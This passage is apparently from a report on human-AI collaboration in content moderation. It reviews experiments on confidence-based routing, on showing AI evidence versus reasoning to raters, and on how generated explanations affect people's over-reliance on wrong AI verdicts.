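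### When an unfaithful reason is good enough

An explanation that doesn't state a classifier's actual reasons can still help a moderator, because the classifier can flag a real violation for a bad reason. If the explanation cites the phrase "Send them back" and the rule against calls for exclusion, the moderator can check for herself whether the phrase breaks the rule.

This works only if the moderator can check everything the reason relies on. Hive reports that customers particularly wanted explanations for posts in foreign languages. A moderator who can't read the post has to trust the explanation's account of it, and a well-written argument for a wrong score could mislead her. A translation, or a colleague who speaks the language, would help her more.

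Checking posts one by one also can't show whether a judge treats people equally. Suppose it flags unknown users' calls for exclusion but allows the same calls from doctors. The reason given for each flag cites a real violation, so the moderator correctly upholds them all, but she never sees the doctors' comments. To discover the difference, the platform would have to give the judge the same comments under different authors' names.

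## Google DeepMind's fact-checking experiment: showing evidence or showing reasoning

A moderator has to check an LLM's reasoning before she can rely on it, but persuasive reasoning may sway her before she does. A platform could instead show her only the evidence she would use to check it. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) compared the two approaches at Google DeepMind in *Human-AI Complementarity*. Raters judged whether sentences from Google's chatbot Gemini were true, and most raters saw some part of an AI fact-checker's output beside each sentence.

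The team chose fact-checking partly because its correct answers are arguably more objective than judgements of preference or quality (Bridgers, 2024, *Scalable Oversight*). The researchers took 1,918 sentences from answers Gemini gave to real users in late 2023 and early 2024. Three trained fact-checkers labelled each sentence accurate or inaccurate, and the majority decided the correct label.

### How the AI checked a sentence

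The AI fact-checker was an LLM judge, a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro that the researchers had trained on people's worked examples. The paper shows its output for a sentence about strawberries being a good source of vitamin C:

1. It split the sentence into two claims: that strawberries contain vitamin C, and that the amount is a significant share of what people need each day.
2. It searched the web for pages that supported or contradicted each claim.
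3. It selected quotations as evidence, including one that adults need 40 mg a day and another that 100 g of strawberries contain 58.8 mg.
4. It explained, citing this evidence, why each claim was accurate.
5. It gave a verdict on the whole sentence, which counts as accurate only if every claim is.

A separate program rejected any output whose quotations didn't match the search results word for word. The AI could therefore choose a misleading quotation but couldn't invent one.

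The AI repeated this process 50 times for each sentence, and on average about 33 attempts passed the program's checks. The most common verdict among those attempts became the AI's answer, and the share of them that gave this verdict became its confidence. For example, if 33 attempts pass and 20 call a sentence accurate while 13 call it inaccurate, the AI's answer is "accurate" and its confidence is 20/33, or 0.61. Because there are only two verdicts, confidence can't fall below 0.5.

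This number measures how consistently the AI reaches the same verdict. In the experiment it also matched the AI's accuracy fairly well, but it may not for every model, since an AI that made the same mistake in every attempt would still have a confidence of 1.

### Sending the doubtful sentences to people

The AI was right on 87.7% of the sentences. The 475 people recruited through Prolific, a website for finding study participants, were right 75.1% of the time without the AI's help. Several people judged each sentence, and taking their majority vote raised accuracy to 80.6% according to the main text, or 84.7% according to the appendix. Both figures are below the AI's accuracy.

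Confidence-based routing accepts the AI's verdict when its confidence is above a threshold and otherwise uses people's verdict. Jain and colleagues set the threshold at 0.62, which sent 280 of the 1,918 sentences to people. On those 280, the AI was right 60.5% of the time, compared with 71.3% for people's majority vote.

The 280 sentences are 14.6% of the set, so using people's verdicts for them adds 0.146 × (71.3 − 60.5), or about 1.6 percentage points. Overall accuracy rose from 87.7% to 89.3%, which is complementary performance because it was better than either the AI or people alone. The researchers chose the threshold using the same sentences they measured the result on, which tends to inflate it. However, a range of thresholds below 0.74 also beat the AI alone.

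Routing also left many of the AI's mistakes unreviewed. Judging from the figures, the AI made about 236 mistakes, and about 111 of them were in the 280 sentences that went to people. The other 125 or so, more than half, were in sentences on which the AI was confident. A platform that uses routing therefore needs people to check a random sample of the confident decisions too.

Earlier evidence supports routing by confidence in moderation. Kivlichan, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring and Improving Model-Moderator Collaboration using Uncertainty Estimation*, found that choosing comments for review by the model's uncertainty consistently worked better than choosing them by toxicity score. This makes sense, since confirming that an obviously toxic comment is toxic doesn't correct any errors.

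A newer study is less encouraging. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, a project that Jain led, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) tested routing with GPT-5-mini on a mixture of tasks, including science questions, long texts and spotting deception. They chose thresholds on one set of questions and measured accuracy on another. Routing raised accuracy from 68.9% to 69.3%, a gain too small to distinguish from chance. People were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of the questions, so even perfect routing could have added at most 8.9 points.

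On the deception tasks, the AI's confidence didn't indicate whether it was right. A platform can't assume that an LLM will have low confidence on the posts it misjudges, especially when the people who write them are trying to hide what they mean.

### Nine kinds of help

Jain and colleagues then tested whether the AI could help people with the doubtful sentences, even though it was worse at judging them than people were. They assigned new tasks to ten separate groups, averaging 72 people each. Everyone could search the web. One group had no help from the AI, and the other nine saw different parts of its output:

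- one group saw its searches and their results;
- one saw the search results and the quotations it had selected as evidence;
- six saw various combinations of its reasoning (together with the evidence), its verdicts and its confidence;
- one saw two complete outputs, one arguing that the sentence was accurate and the other that it was inaccurate.

The interface warned people in several places that the AI's information could be misleading. The table shows people's individual accuracy on the 280 doubtful sentences, for the groups with the most informative results. "No clear change" means the difference from the unaided group could be due to chance.

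| What people saw | All 280 sentences | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 69.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results | 68.7% | No clear change | No clear change |
| Search results and evidence | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | 86% | Significantly lower |
| Evidence, reasoning, verdicts and confidence | No clear change | 84% | Significantly lower |
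| Arguments for both verdicts | 64.9% | No clear change | No clear change |

Search results with evidence were the only kind of help that significantly raised overall accuracy. The AI was right on 60.5% of these sentences and wrong on 39.5%, so the overall figure for this group is:

0.605 × 79.3% + 0.395 × 64.0% = 73.3%

The AI's evidence made people eight points more accurate when the AI was right, and left their accuracy about the same when it was wrong. The size of the overall gain is uncertain, partly because the paper gives the unaided group's accuracy as 69.3% in a chart and 67.3% in its appendix, which makes the gain either four or six points.

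### Why the reasoning didn't raise accuracy

Adding reasoning and verdicts raised people's accuracy most when the AI was right and lowered it most when the AI was wrong. The paper's text doesn't state how accurate people were when the AI was wrong, but the other figures imply about 45%, because 0.605 × 86% + 0.395 × 45% is about 69.8%. People without help were right on 61.5% of the sentences the AI got wrong. The reasoning and verdicts added about 15 points where the AI was right and took away about 16 where it was wrong, so they made little difference overall.

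*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, describes a risk that raters who are "spoon-fed" an answer with a persuasive explanation might always defer to the AI. The raters in this experiment didn't always defer. They correctly judged nearly half of the sentences the AI got wrong, which means they rejected its verdict on those sentences. But they would have caught more of the AI's errors without its help.

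The experiment shows less clearly which part of the output misled people. Showing the overall verdict with the AI's confidence, but no reasoning, also made people significantly less accurate when the AI was wrong. People shown the verdict alone, or the reasoning without verdicts, were also less accurate in those cases, but not significantly so. Jain and colleagues conclude that people tend to over-rely on a verdict when something else accompanies it. However, at least one of the nonsignificant differences came close to significance, so a larger study might find that verdicts or reasoning mislead people on their own.

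The researchers also tested whether money would make people more careful. They offered new groups a bonus equal to their hourly pay if at least 80% of their answers were right. The bonus didn't eliminate over-reliance. When the AI was wrong, people who saw its reasoning and verdicts still did significantly worse than unaided people.

The experiment gives weaker support for showing evidence alone than for the finding that reasoning with verdicts can mislead. The overall gain from evidence had a p-value of 0.023, but the researchers compared nine kinds of help with the same unaided group. If none of them had any effect, the chance that at least one would produce a result this strong could be as high as 9 × 0.023, or about 21%. In the groups with a bonus, people with evidence scored 72.4% and unaided people scored 68.9%, a difference that could easily be chance. The difference between evidence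 alone (73.3%) and evidence with reasoning and verdicts (69.8%) was also not statistically significant. The results are stronger on which errors people catch than on which display gives the highest accuracy.

Xu and colleagues found a similar imbalance when they showed people GPT-5-mini's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. On questions where the AI's confidence was low, people's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%. The gain was 17.4 points where the AI's answer was right but only 5.3 points where it was wrong, and the smaller gain could be due to chance. Xu and colleagues call this over-reliance, but it doesn't meet Jain and colleagues' definition, because people did no worse than they would have unaided. Still, the answers and explanations did little to help people correct the AI's errors, which was the main reason for asking them.

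All nine kinds of help also made people slower, and search results alone slowed them most. Across the ten groups, people judged about 14 sentences an hour, or one every four minutes. Snap's moderators spent about 18 seconds on a post, which is enough time to read one relevant quotation but not several pages of search results. A platform would probably have to reserve this kind of help for the few posts that justify a longer review.

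### Arguments for both verdicts

Only the group that saw arguments for both verdicts had an accuracy clearly below both figures for unaided people, though even this difference could be due to chance. They did no better than the unaided group when the AI was right and no worse when it was wrong. Jain and colleagues suggest they may have ignored the arguments. The text was twice as long as in any other group, and nobody had trained the AI to argue both sides.

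The result agrees on one point with Sekwenz and colleagues' experiment on reporting illegal posts: showing more than one side reduced the damage from wrong advice. But the raters also lost the benefit of correct advice. They had two long documents to read and no way to ask about them.

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) had two copies of GPT-4o argue for opposite answers about a COVID-19 claim. The person judging the claim could question either copy over three rounds. Judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% before the debate to 70.1% after it. When a single copy argued for a randomly chosen answer, accuracy went from 61.4% to 60.0%.

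This debate may have worked better than the one-turn version because of the questions or the additional rounds, but the claims and participants also differed. Sessions averaged about 11 minutes. A platform could perhaps spend that long on an appeal that affects many other posts, but not on ordinary items in a queue.

### What changed with practice

Jain and colleagues needed several ratings per sentence to combine routing with evidence, so they ran another wave in which everybody saw search results and evidence. Individual accuracy on the 280 sentences was 75.1%, and a majority vote raised it to 84.5%. Using these votes for the doubtful sentences and the AI's verdicts for the rest gave an overall accuracy of 91.3%, compared with 89.3% when people had no help.

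Some of those two points may be due to practice rather than evidence, as Jain and colleagues acknowledge, because the additional wave was open to people who had taken part before.

| Who judged the 280 doubtful sentences | Accuracy on all 1,918 sentences |
|---|---|
| The AI | 87.7% |
| First wave, no help | 89.3% |
| Additional wave, evidence | 91.3% |
| Later wave, no help | 90.3% |
| Later wave, evidence | 90.5% |
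| Later wave, evidence, reasoning and verdicts | 89.3% |
| Later wave, evidence, reasoning, verdicts and confidence | 88.9% |

All the human figures in this table use majority votes. The later wave had fewer ratings per sentence than the first, so the fairest comparisons are between results within the later wave. In that wave, people did only 0.2 points better with evidence than without help.

By the later wave, individual accuracy without help had risen from 75.1% to 82.7% on the whole set. On the 280 doubtful sentences, it was now 74.1%, about the same as the 73.3% that less practised people had reached with evidence. Evidence no longer made a measurable difference on these sentences. Showing the evidence, reasoning, verdicts and confidence together significantly lowered accuracy from 74.1% to 70.0%, though it had made no clear difference to the average accuracy of less practised people.

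This matters for platforms because their moderators do the same work every day. A display that helps during a one-week trial could be useless or harmful a few months later. Testing explanations on new moderators and then giving them to everyone would also be a mistake. Training moderators might help as much as showing them evidence, without adding to the time they spend on each post.

Practice is a plausible reason for the improvement, but the study didn't randomly assign raters to practise, so it can't rule out other explanations. The raters came from the same pool and had worked on this task and on other teams' fact-checking tasks, but the more capable ones may have been more likely to return. People could also take part in more than one experiment in the later wave.

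### What could serve as evidence in moderation

The raters in these experiments were not professional moderators, and they judged factual claims that they could look up. A food database can confirm how much vitamin C is in a strawberry, but no web page can confirm that the comment about the boat is a call to exclude refugees, which is the kind of judgment a hate-speech rule requires. The experiments did not test evidence for moderation decisions, so the following suggestions are inferences from them.

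| Possible evidence | How it might help with the boat comment | How it might mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Context, such as the news story and the thread | It could show whether "them" means refugees | An LLM might select only the most hostile replies |
| Precedents, meaning earlier decisions on similar comments | They could show how the platform has applied the rule | An earlier decision may be wrong, or the comments may differ in an important way |
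| The rule's text, including its exceptions | It could show whether the ban covers indirect demands to leave | It can't show what the writer meant |

Context, such as the replies in a thread, is the closest equivalent to the quotations in the fact-checking experiment because it exists independently of the AI's verdict. Software can copy a reply exactly and link to the thread, so the moderator can check that the AI hasn't invented or shortened it.

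Precedents need more care because each one comes with a decision. If a moderator sees five similar comments that colleagues removed, she may follow their decisions much as the raters followed the AI's verdicts. The platform could choose precedents by how similar the comments are, regardless of whether they were removed, and include the reason for each decision. She could then compare the current comment with both removed comments and ones left up.

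The rule's text may help least, since experienced moderators such as Snap's already know it. It might help more on posts where the decision depends on the wording of an exception, and a platform could show only that exception.

Even accurate evidence can mislead if an AI chooses it badly. Jain and colleagues counted the AI as right or wrong by its verdict, not by the quality of its evidence. The AI may sometimes have drawn the wrong conclusion from a good source, which a rater could then use to reach the right answer. That might explain why evidence did no measurable harm when the verdict was wrong. If the AI had found only unreliable pages, the evidence might have misled people too. To find out, the researchers would have needed to judge the evidence separately from the verdict.

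Research is moving somewhat closer to moderation. Manifund's *Human AI Complementarity for Identifying Harm* describes a project led by Jain in spring 2026 that planned to test routing and new kinds of assistance on the task of identifying harm in conversations with AI. Jain has also left Google DeepMind to start a nonprofit, Sampura Research. *Sampura Research Human AI Complementarity for Alignment* describes its plans to build judges that combine people and AI, and to compare them on a public leaderboard. One commenter asked how the nonprofit would score judgements on subjects where reasonable people could disagree, such as cultural bias.

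Bridgers, Jain and colleagues had a similar exchange with a reader about human values. They argued that people are by definition the source of information about what people value. The reader agreed, but objected that people give different answers in different circumstances, so researchers can't treat each answer as correct. Likewise, a platform's moderation staff decide what its rules mean, but may disagree about a particular comment.

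That makes low confidence harder to interpret than it was in fact-checking. If an LLM labels the boat comment a violation in 29 of 50 attempts, it may lack context from the thread. But moderators who have read the whole thread might also disagree, because the rule is unclear about whether telling people to go "back on the boat" counts as a call for exclusion. More evidence about the comment would help in the first case, but in the second the policy writer would have to clarify the rule.

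## Three studies of generated explanations that reached different answers

In Google DeepMind's fact-checking experiment, the AI's reasoning and verdicts did not make raters more accurate overall. Three other recent studies tested generated explanations using similar designs. People saw answers from an AI that was wrong in 40% or 50% of cases, and some also saw an explanation. The explanations helped people a great deal in one study, made them agree more with both right and wrong answers in another, and made no measurable difference in the third.

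### A large gain on law-school questions

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) studied 80 university students in four groups of 20. Each student was given ten questions from the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools, each with a short argument and four possible answers. ChatGPT-5 supplied the AI's answers, and the researchers chose the questions so that six of those answers were right and four were wrong.

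| What students saw | Accuracy | Followed the AI when it was right | Corrected the AI when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's answer | 48.5% | 62.5% | 27.5% |
| Answer and LLM explanation | 72.5% | 89.2% | 47.5% |
| Answer and expert explanation | 55.5% | 68.3% | 36.2% |
| Answer and probability of each option | 47.0% | 55.0% | 35.0% |

Students who saw LLM explanations followed more of the AI's right answers and corrected more of its wrong ones. These two effects rarely appear together in experiments with explanations. The students still corrected fewer than half of the AI's errors.

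The students with LLM explanations also scored higher than the AI did alone (60%). But no group worked without the AI, so the study can't show complementary performance. The evidence is weaker for error correction than for accuracy. The paper gives the same test statistic for both, which may be a copying error, and reports pairwise comparisons between groups only for accuracy.

The LLM explanations had an unusual form, which may have affected the results. The prompt asked ChatGPT-5 for a sentence or two about each of the four options, and the researchers showed students the output unedited, so students seem to have been able to compare the AI's choice with the alternatives.

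The other task used RAVEN matrices, visual puzzles in which people choose which of eight images completes a pattern. A hundred students solved ten puzzles each, and the AI was again right on six. Students without the AI scored 24.6%, and the four groups with it scored between 53.5% and 60.5%. Nothing the researchers added to the AI's answer made a significant difference.

Probabilities worked best on the puzzles, with 60.5% accuracy. Students who saw them corrected 37.5% of the AI's errors, compared with 16.2% for students who saw LLM explanations, though these differences could be due to chance. The probabilities came from a network trained on such puzzles, and the explanations came from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so the groups differed in more than format. On the LSAT questions, ChatGPT-5 often gave very high probabilities to wrong answers, which may be why probabilities didn't help there.

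In a smaller experiment, 27 students answered each puzzle alone, again after seeing the AI's answer, and again after seeing an explanation. Their accuracy was 37.0% alone, 49.8% after seeing the answer, and 48.8% after seeing the explanation. Their confidence hardly changed when they saw the answer but rose from 3.61 to 3.81 on a five-point scale when they saw the explanation.

### More agreement, whether the AI was right or wrong

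In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) asked 308 American adults eight two-option questions each, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. An invented chatbot called Theta answered half of them incorrectly. Each person saw some answers with an explanation, some with three links to sources, some with both and some with neither.

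The researchers told ChatGPT which answer to defend before it wrote the explanations. Its explanations of wrong answers were therefore the same kind of text an LLM would write to defend a classifier's wrong label.

| What people saw | Accuracy when Theta was right | Accuracy when Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer | 67.2% | 21.8% |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 17.2% |
| Answer and sources | 73.4% | 31.8% |
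| Answer, explanation and sources | 79.9% | 23.1% |

Explanations made people more likely to agree with Theta whether its answer was right or wrong, while sources helped them accept right answers and reject wrong ones. People rated the explanations of wrong answers as highly as those of right answers. Without sources, they rated how well Theta justified its answer at an average of 5.51 out of 7 when it was wrong and 5.52 when it was right.

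Three of the 12 explanations of wrong answers contradicted themselves. For example, one claimed that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave Brazil's population as 213 million and the continent's as 430 million. People agreed with the wrong answer 69.7% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 83.3% of the time when it was consistent. However, the contradictions arose by accident and in only three questions, which people may have found easier for other reasons.

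### No clear effect beside the evidence

In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) tested explanations on 208 people recruited online. The study, which is also a chapter of the thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, found that trust scores were only moderately related to reliance. Each person saw eight claims, each with an AI's verdict and its certainty as a percentage. Half of the verdicts were wrong. The same page had two documents that the AI had used as evidence, each in a box that opened with one click.

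One group saw no further explanation, another saw an explanation of the verdict, and a third saw an explanation of why the AI was certain or uncertain. For each claim, people chose whether to use the AI's verdict or do more research.

People used 72.8% of the right verdicts and 35.5% of the wrong ones when they had no explanation. The figures were 76.1% and 39.5% with an explanation of the verdict, and 71.4% and 32.1% with an explanation of the uncertainty. None of these differences was statistically significant.

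Warren and colleagues conclude that explanations don't necessarily increase over-reliance when people have the evidence. Participants described comparing the explanations with the evidence, and one wrote, "Sometimes by reading the explanations I could spot errors in the AI's logic." But explanations also seem to have made people check less. People without explanations were more likely to open all the documents (83%) than people in the two groups with them (55% and 57%).

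Warren and colleagues' findings are closer to Kim and colleagues' than they first appear. In Warren and colleagues' study, explanations of the verdict raised the use of wrong verdicts by 4.0 percentage points. In Kim and colleagues' study, explanations without sources raised agreement with wrong answers by 4.6 points. Warren and colleagues chose their sample size to detect a medium-sized effect, so they could easily have missed one this small. The studies differ more clearly on right answers, where the gain was 3.3 points in Warren and colleagues' study and 11.0 in Kim and colleagues'.

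The LSAT result stands further apart, because explanations there raised error correction by 20 points.

### Can the reader check the explanation?

In *In Search of Verifiability*, Fok and Weld (2023) argue that an explanation improves decisions only as far as it lets the reader verify the AI's answer, and that explanations often fail because they don't allow this. If an AI claims that a maze has a way out and draws the path, anyone can check whether the path crosses a wall. When an explanation highlights the words that influenced a classifier, readers can't tell from the highlights whether the label is right.

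Fok and Weld list 29 tests of explanations from earlier papers. In all five tests where they judged that the explanation allowed verification, people and AI together did better than either alone. The combination did not do better in 21 of the other 24, including Carton and colleagues' test of highlights on toxic comments. It did in the remaining three, but people did just as well with only the AI's answer and its confidence. Fok and Weld classified the explanations themselves after the results were published, so the pattern is weaker evidence than a prediction made in advance.

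The theory fits much of what happened in the three studies. An LSAT question contains everything needed to answer it, so students could check each comment against the argument. Theta's population figures came from outside the page, and readers couldn't check them without following a link. When an explanation contradicted itself, though, they could find the error by comparing 213 million with 430 million. In Warren and colleagues' study, people could compare the explanation with the documents.

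Fok and Weld also predicted something close to the LSAT result. In their example, an AI has to name the nearest of a maze's three exits. They conjectured that drawing only the path to the AI's chosen exit would help little, because the reader would still have to find the other two paths, but that drawing the shortest path to each exit would allow a quick comparison. ChatGPT-5's comments on all four options may have helped for the same reason.

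Students did much worse with the expert explanations than with ChatGPT-5's. Cohen and colleagues took the expert explanations from an earlier LSAT experiment, whose explanations Fok and Weld had classed as not allowing verification. This is a further hint that the conjecture is right, but the two sets had different writers as well as different content. To test the conjecture, researchers would have to show some students only ChatGPT-5's comment on its chosen answer and others its comments on all four.

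The puzzle results are a problem for the theory, because LLM explanations didn't help even though everything needed to check the AI's answer was on the page there too. Cohen and colleagues suggest that readers had to do the hard work of translating sentences about shapes back into shapes. Being able to check an explanation helps little if checking takes as much effort as solving the puzzle.

### What checking costs

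Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, propose that people weigh effort against the benefit of being right, not necessarily consciously, when they choose whether to do a task themselves, check the AI's answer, or accept it without checking. An explanation should reduce over-reliance when it makes checking much easier than doing the task.

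The researchers tested this in five studies with 731 people, who looked for the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI. In easy mazes, people accepted the AI's wrong answers as often with explanations as without. In harder mazes, explanations reduced over-reliance, because following the AI's path was much less work than solving the maze. Explanations that were easier to read reduced it further, and so did higher pay for correct answers.

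The effect of pay may depend on the task. A bonus didn't stop over-reliance in Google DeepMind's experiment, perhaps because checking a factual claim remained difficult whatever people earned.

People may have used the evidence so differently in the other two studies because checking it took more effort in one than in the other. Participants in Kim and colleagues' study had to leave the page to read a source. They clicked on at least one source in only 26% of the cases where sources were available, and 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on any. When people did click, they spent about twice as long on the question. Warren and colleagues put the documents inside the page, and 64% of their participants opened both documents for every claim.

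Those figures don't isolate the effect of the extra effort, because Warren and colleagues' explanations also referred to the documents directly, and people could choose to do more research instead of committing to an answer. In Kim and colleagues' study, when Theta was wrong, people with sources agreed with it 68.2% of the time without an explanation and 76.9% with one. Having sources available didn't cancel the persuasive effect of the explanations, perhaps because most people didn't open them.

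The benefit of checking depends on how often the AI is wrong. Suppose a check takes one minute and catches any error in the answer. If half of the AI's answers are wrong, a person finds an error every two minutes on average. If 5% are wrong, finding one takes 20 minutes on average. Someone who would check conscientiously in an experiment might reasonably stop doing so at work if errors are rarer there.

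### How good people are without the AI

Readers also need enough knowledge to recognise a bad argument. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is a meta-analysis that statistically combines the results of 106 experiments. It reports differences as Hedges' *g*, the gap between two groups measured in standard deviations. A *g* of 0.5 is conventionally a medium-sized effect.

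On average, people with an AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (*g* = −0.23). The combination beat both when people were better than the AI (*g* = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (*g* = −0.54). Whether the AI gave explanations made no significant difference.

One of the paper's examples is an experiment by Cabrera and colleagues in which people received descriptions of an AI's weak spots. The AI was 73% accurate on both hotel reviews and birds.

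| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Bird pictures | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues think that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. This would fit the RAVEN puzzles, where students were right only 24.6% of the time without help and rarely caught the AI's errors. It may also fit the results of Kim and colleagues, who chose questions that fewer than half of pilot participants had answered correctly, so people's own guesses tended to agree with Theta's wrong answers.

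The LSAT study is harder to interpret because nobody answered the questions without the AI. Students who saw only the AI's answer corrected 27.5% of its errors, hardly more than the 25% expected from picking one of the four options at random. If they would have done as poorly without the AI, explanations can help even people who find a task difficult. But the AI's wrong answers may have misled them, so they could have scored much higher without it.

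In a newer analysis of 420 papers on generative AI, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026, *AutoAnalysis*) found that AI improved people's performance over working alone by more when it gave explanations. This may be because people accepted more answers from an AI that was better than they were. On average, people working with AI still did worse than the better of the person or the AI alone (*g* = −0.35).

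The comparison of explanations was also exploratory, because the papers that tested them may have differed from the rest in other ways. AI agents selected the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each step.

### How often the AI is wrong

The AI's error rate can't explain much of the disagreement between the three studies, because it was similar in all of them. But it does affect which design a platform should choose. The next table applies the accuracy figures from Kim and colleagues' experiment to other error rates. With *p* as the share of right answers, the overall accuracy is:

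*p* × accuracy when the AI is right + (1 − *p*) × accuracy when it is wrong

The first column of figures uses 29%, the share of flags that were right in the hypothetical moderation queue at its lower threshold.

| | AI right 29% of the time | AI right 50% of the time | AI right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | 35.0% | 44.5% | 62.7% |
| Answer and explanation | 34.9% | 47.7% | 72.1% |
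| Answer and sources | 43.9% | 52.6% | 69.2% |
| Answer, explanation and sources | 39.6% | 51.5% | 74.2% |
| Accepting every answer | 29.0% | 50.0% | 90.0% |

Of the four displays, sources alone work best when the AI is often wrong, and explanations with sources work best when it is usually right. When the AI is right 90% of the time, however, people would do better by accepting every answer. This calculation assumes that people would treat each answer as they did in the experiment, but they would probably come to trust an AI that was nearly always right.

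Fok and Weld question the usual definition of appropriate reliance, which counts every accepted error as a failure. In their extreme example, a person is right 60% of the time and the AI 99.999% of the time, so accepting the AI's answer is sensible even when it turns out to be wrong. They would judge reliance by whether the person followed whoever was more likely to be right. By that standard, a moderator who accepts a wrong flag may have made a good decision with the information she had, although the platform still needs to know about the error.

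### Two posts

The four reasons lead to different predictions for two posts from earlier examples. The first, "immigrants are parasites", breaks a rule against comparing people to insects. The second quotes graffiti containing a slur and ends with "Sums this town up", which could express disgust or approval.

| | "Immigrants are parasites" | The graffiti comment |
|---|---|---|
| Can a moderator check the explanation from the post alone? | Yes, by comparing the words with the rule | No, because both readings fit the words |
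| What does checking cost? | A few seconds, about as long as judging the post | Little if the thread is on the page, more if she has to find it |
| How good is she without the AI? | Probably very good | Possibly little better than guessing, unless she reads the thread |
| How often is the classifier wrong? | Probably seldom on posts this explicit | Probably often, since models confuse quoting slurs with using them |

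For the first post, an explanation should save the moderator a little time at most, because she can see the violation as quickly as she can read about it. Tags saved Snap's moderators a little time, but researchers have not yet tested whether an LLM-written paragraph would do the same.

Explanations should help more when a violation is visible but hard to find, such as one threat in a post of 2,000 words. The moderator could check a quoted threat in seconds instead of reading for several minutes. This task resembles a difficult maze with the path drawn in, but none of these studies tested the moderation version. The explanation wouldn't save her this time if the LLM reported no threat, because she would have to read the whole post to confirm that.

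For the graffiti comment, a fluent explanation without the thread should make moderators accept more flags, whether right or wrong, just as Kim and colleagues' participants accepted more of Theta's answers. Arguments for both readings probably wouldn't help as much as ChatGPT-5's comments on the LSAT options did, because nothing in the comment shows which reading is correct. Quoting the relevant replies should work better than linking to them. These predictions are also untested on moderators, and no experiment described here compared quoting evidence with linking to it.

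Some posts may have no answer that a moderator can verify, even after reading the whole thread. Fok and Weld draw on research about groups, which distinguishes problems with a demonstrably correct solution from matters of judgement. When someone in a group solves a maths problem, the others can see that the solution is correct, but they may never agree on whether a joke is demeaning.

A platform could test several of these predictions at once by showing moderators both kinds of post, with and without explanations, and varying whether the thread is on the page, behind a link or absent. It would also need a group that judged the posts without the AI, which the LSAT, Kim and Warren studies all lacked. If explanations helped moderators catch wrong flags on posts like the graffiti comment even without the thread, that would count against Fok and Weld's theory.
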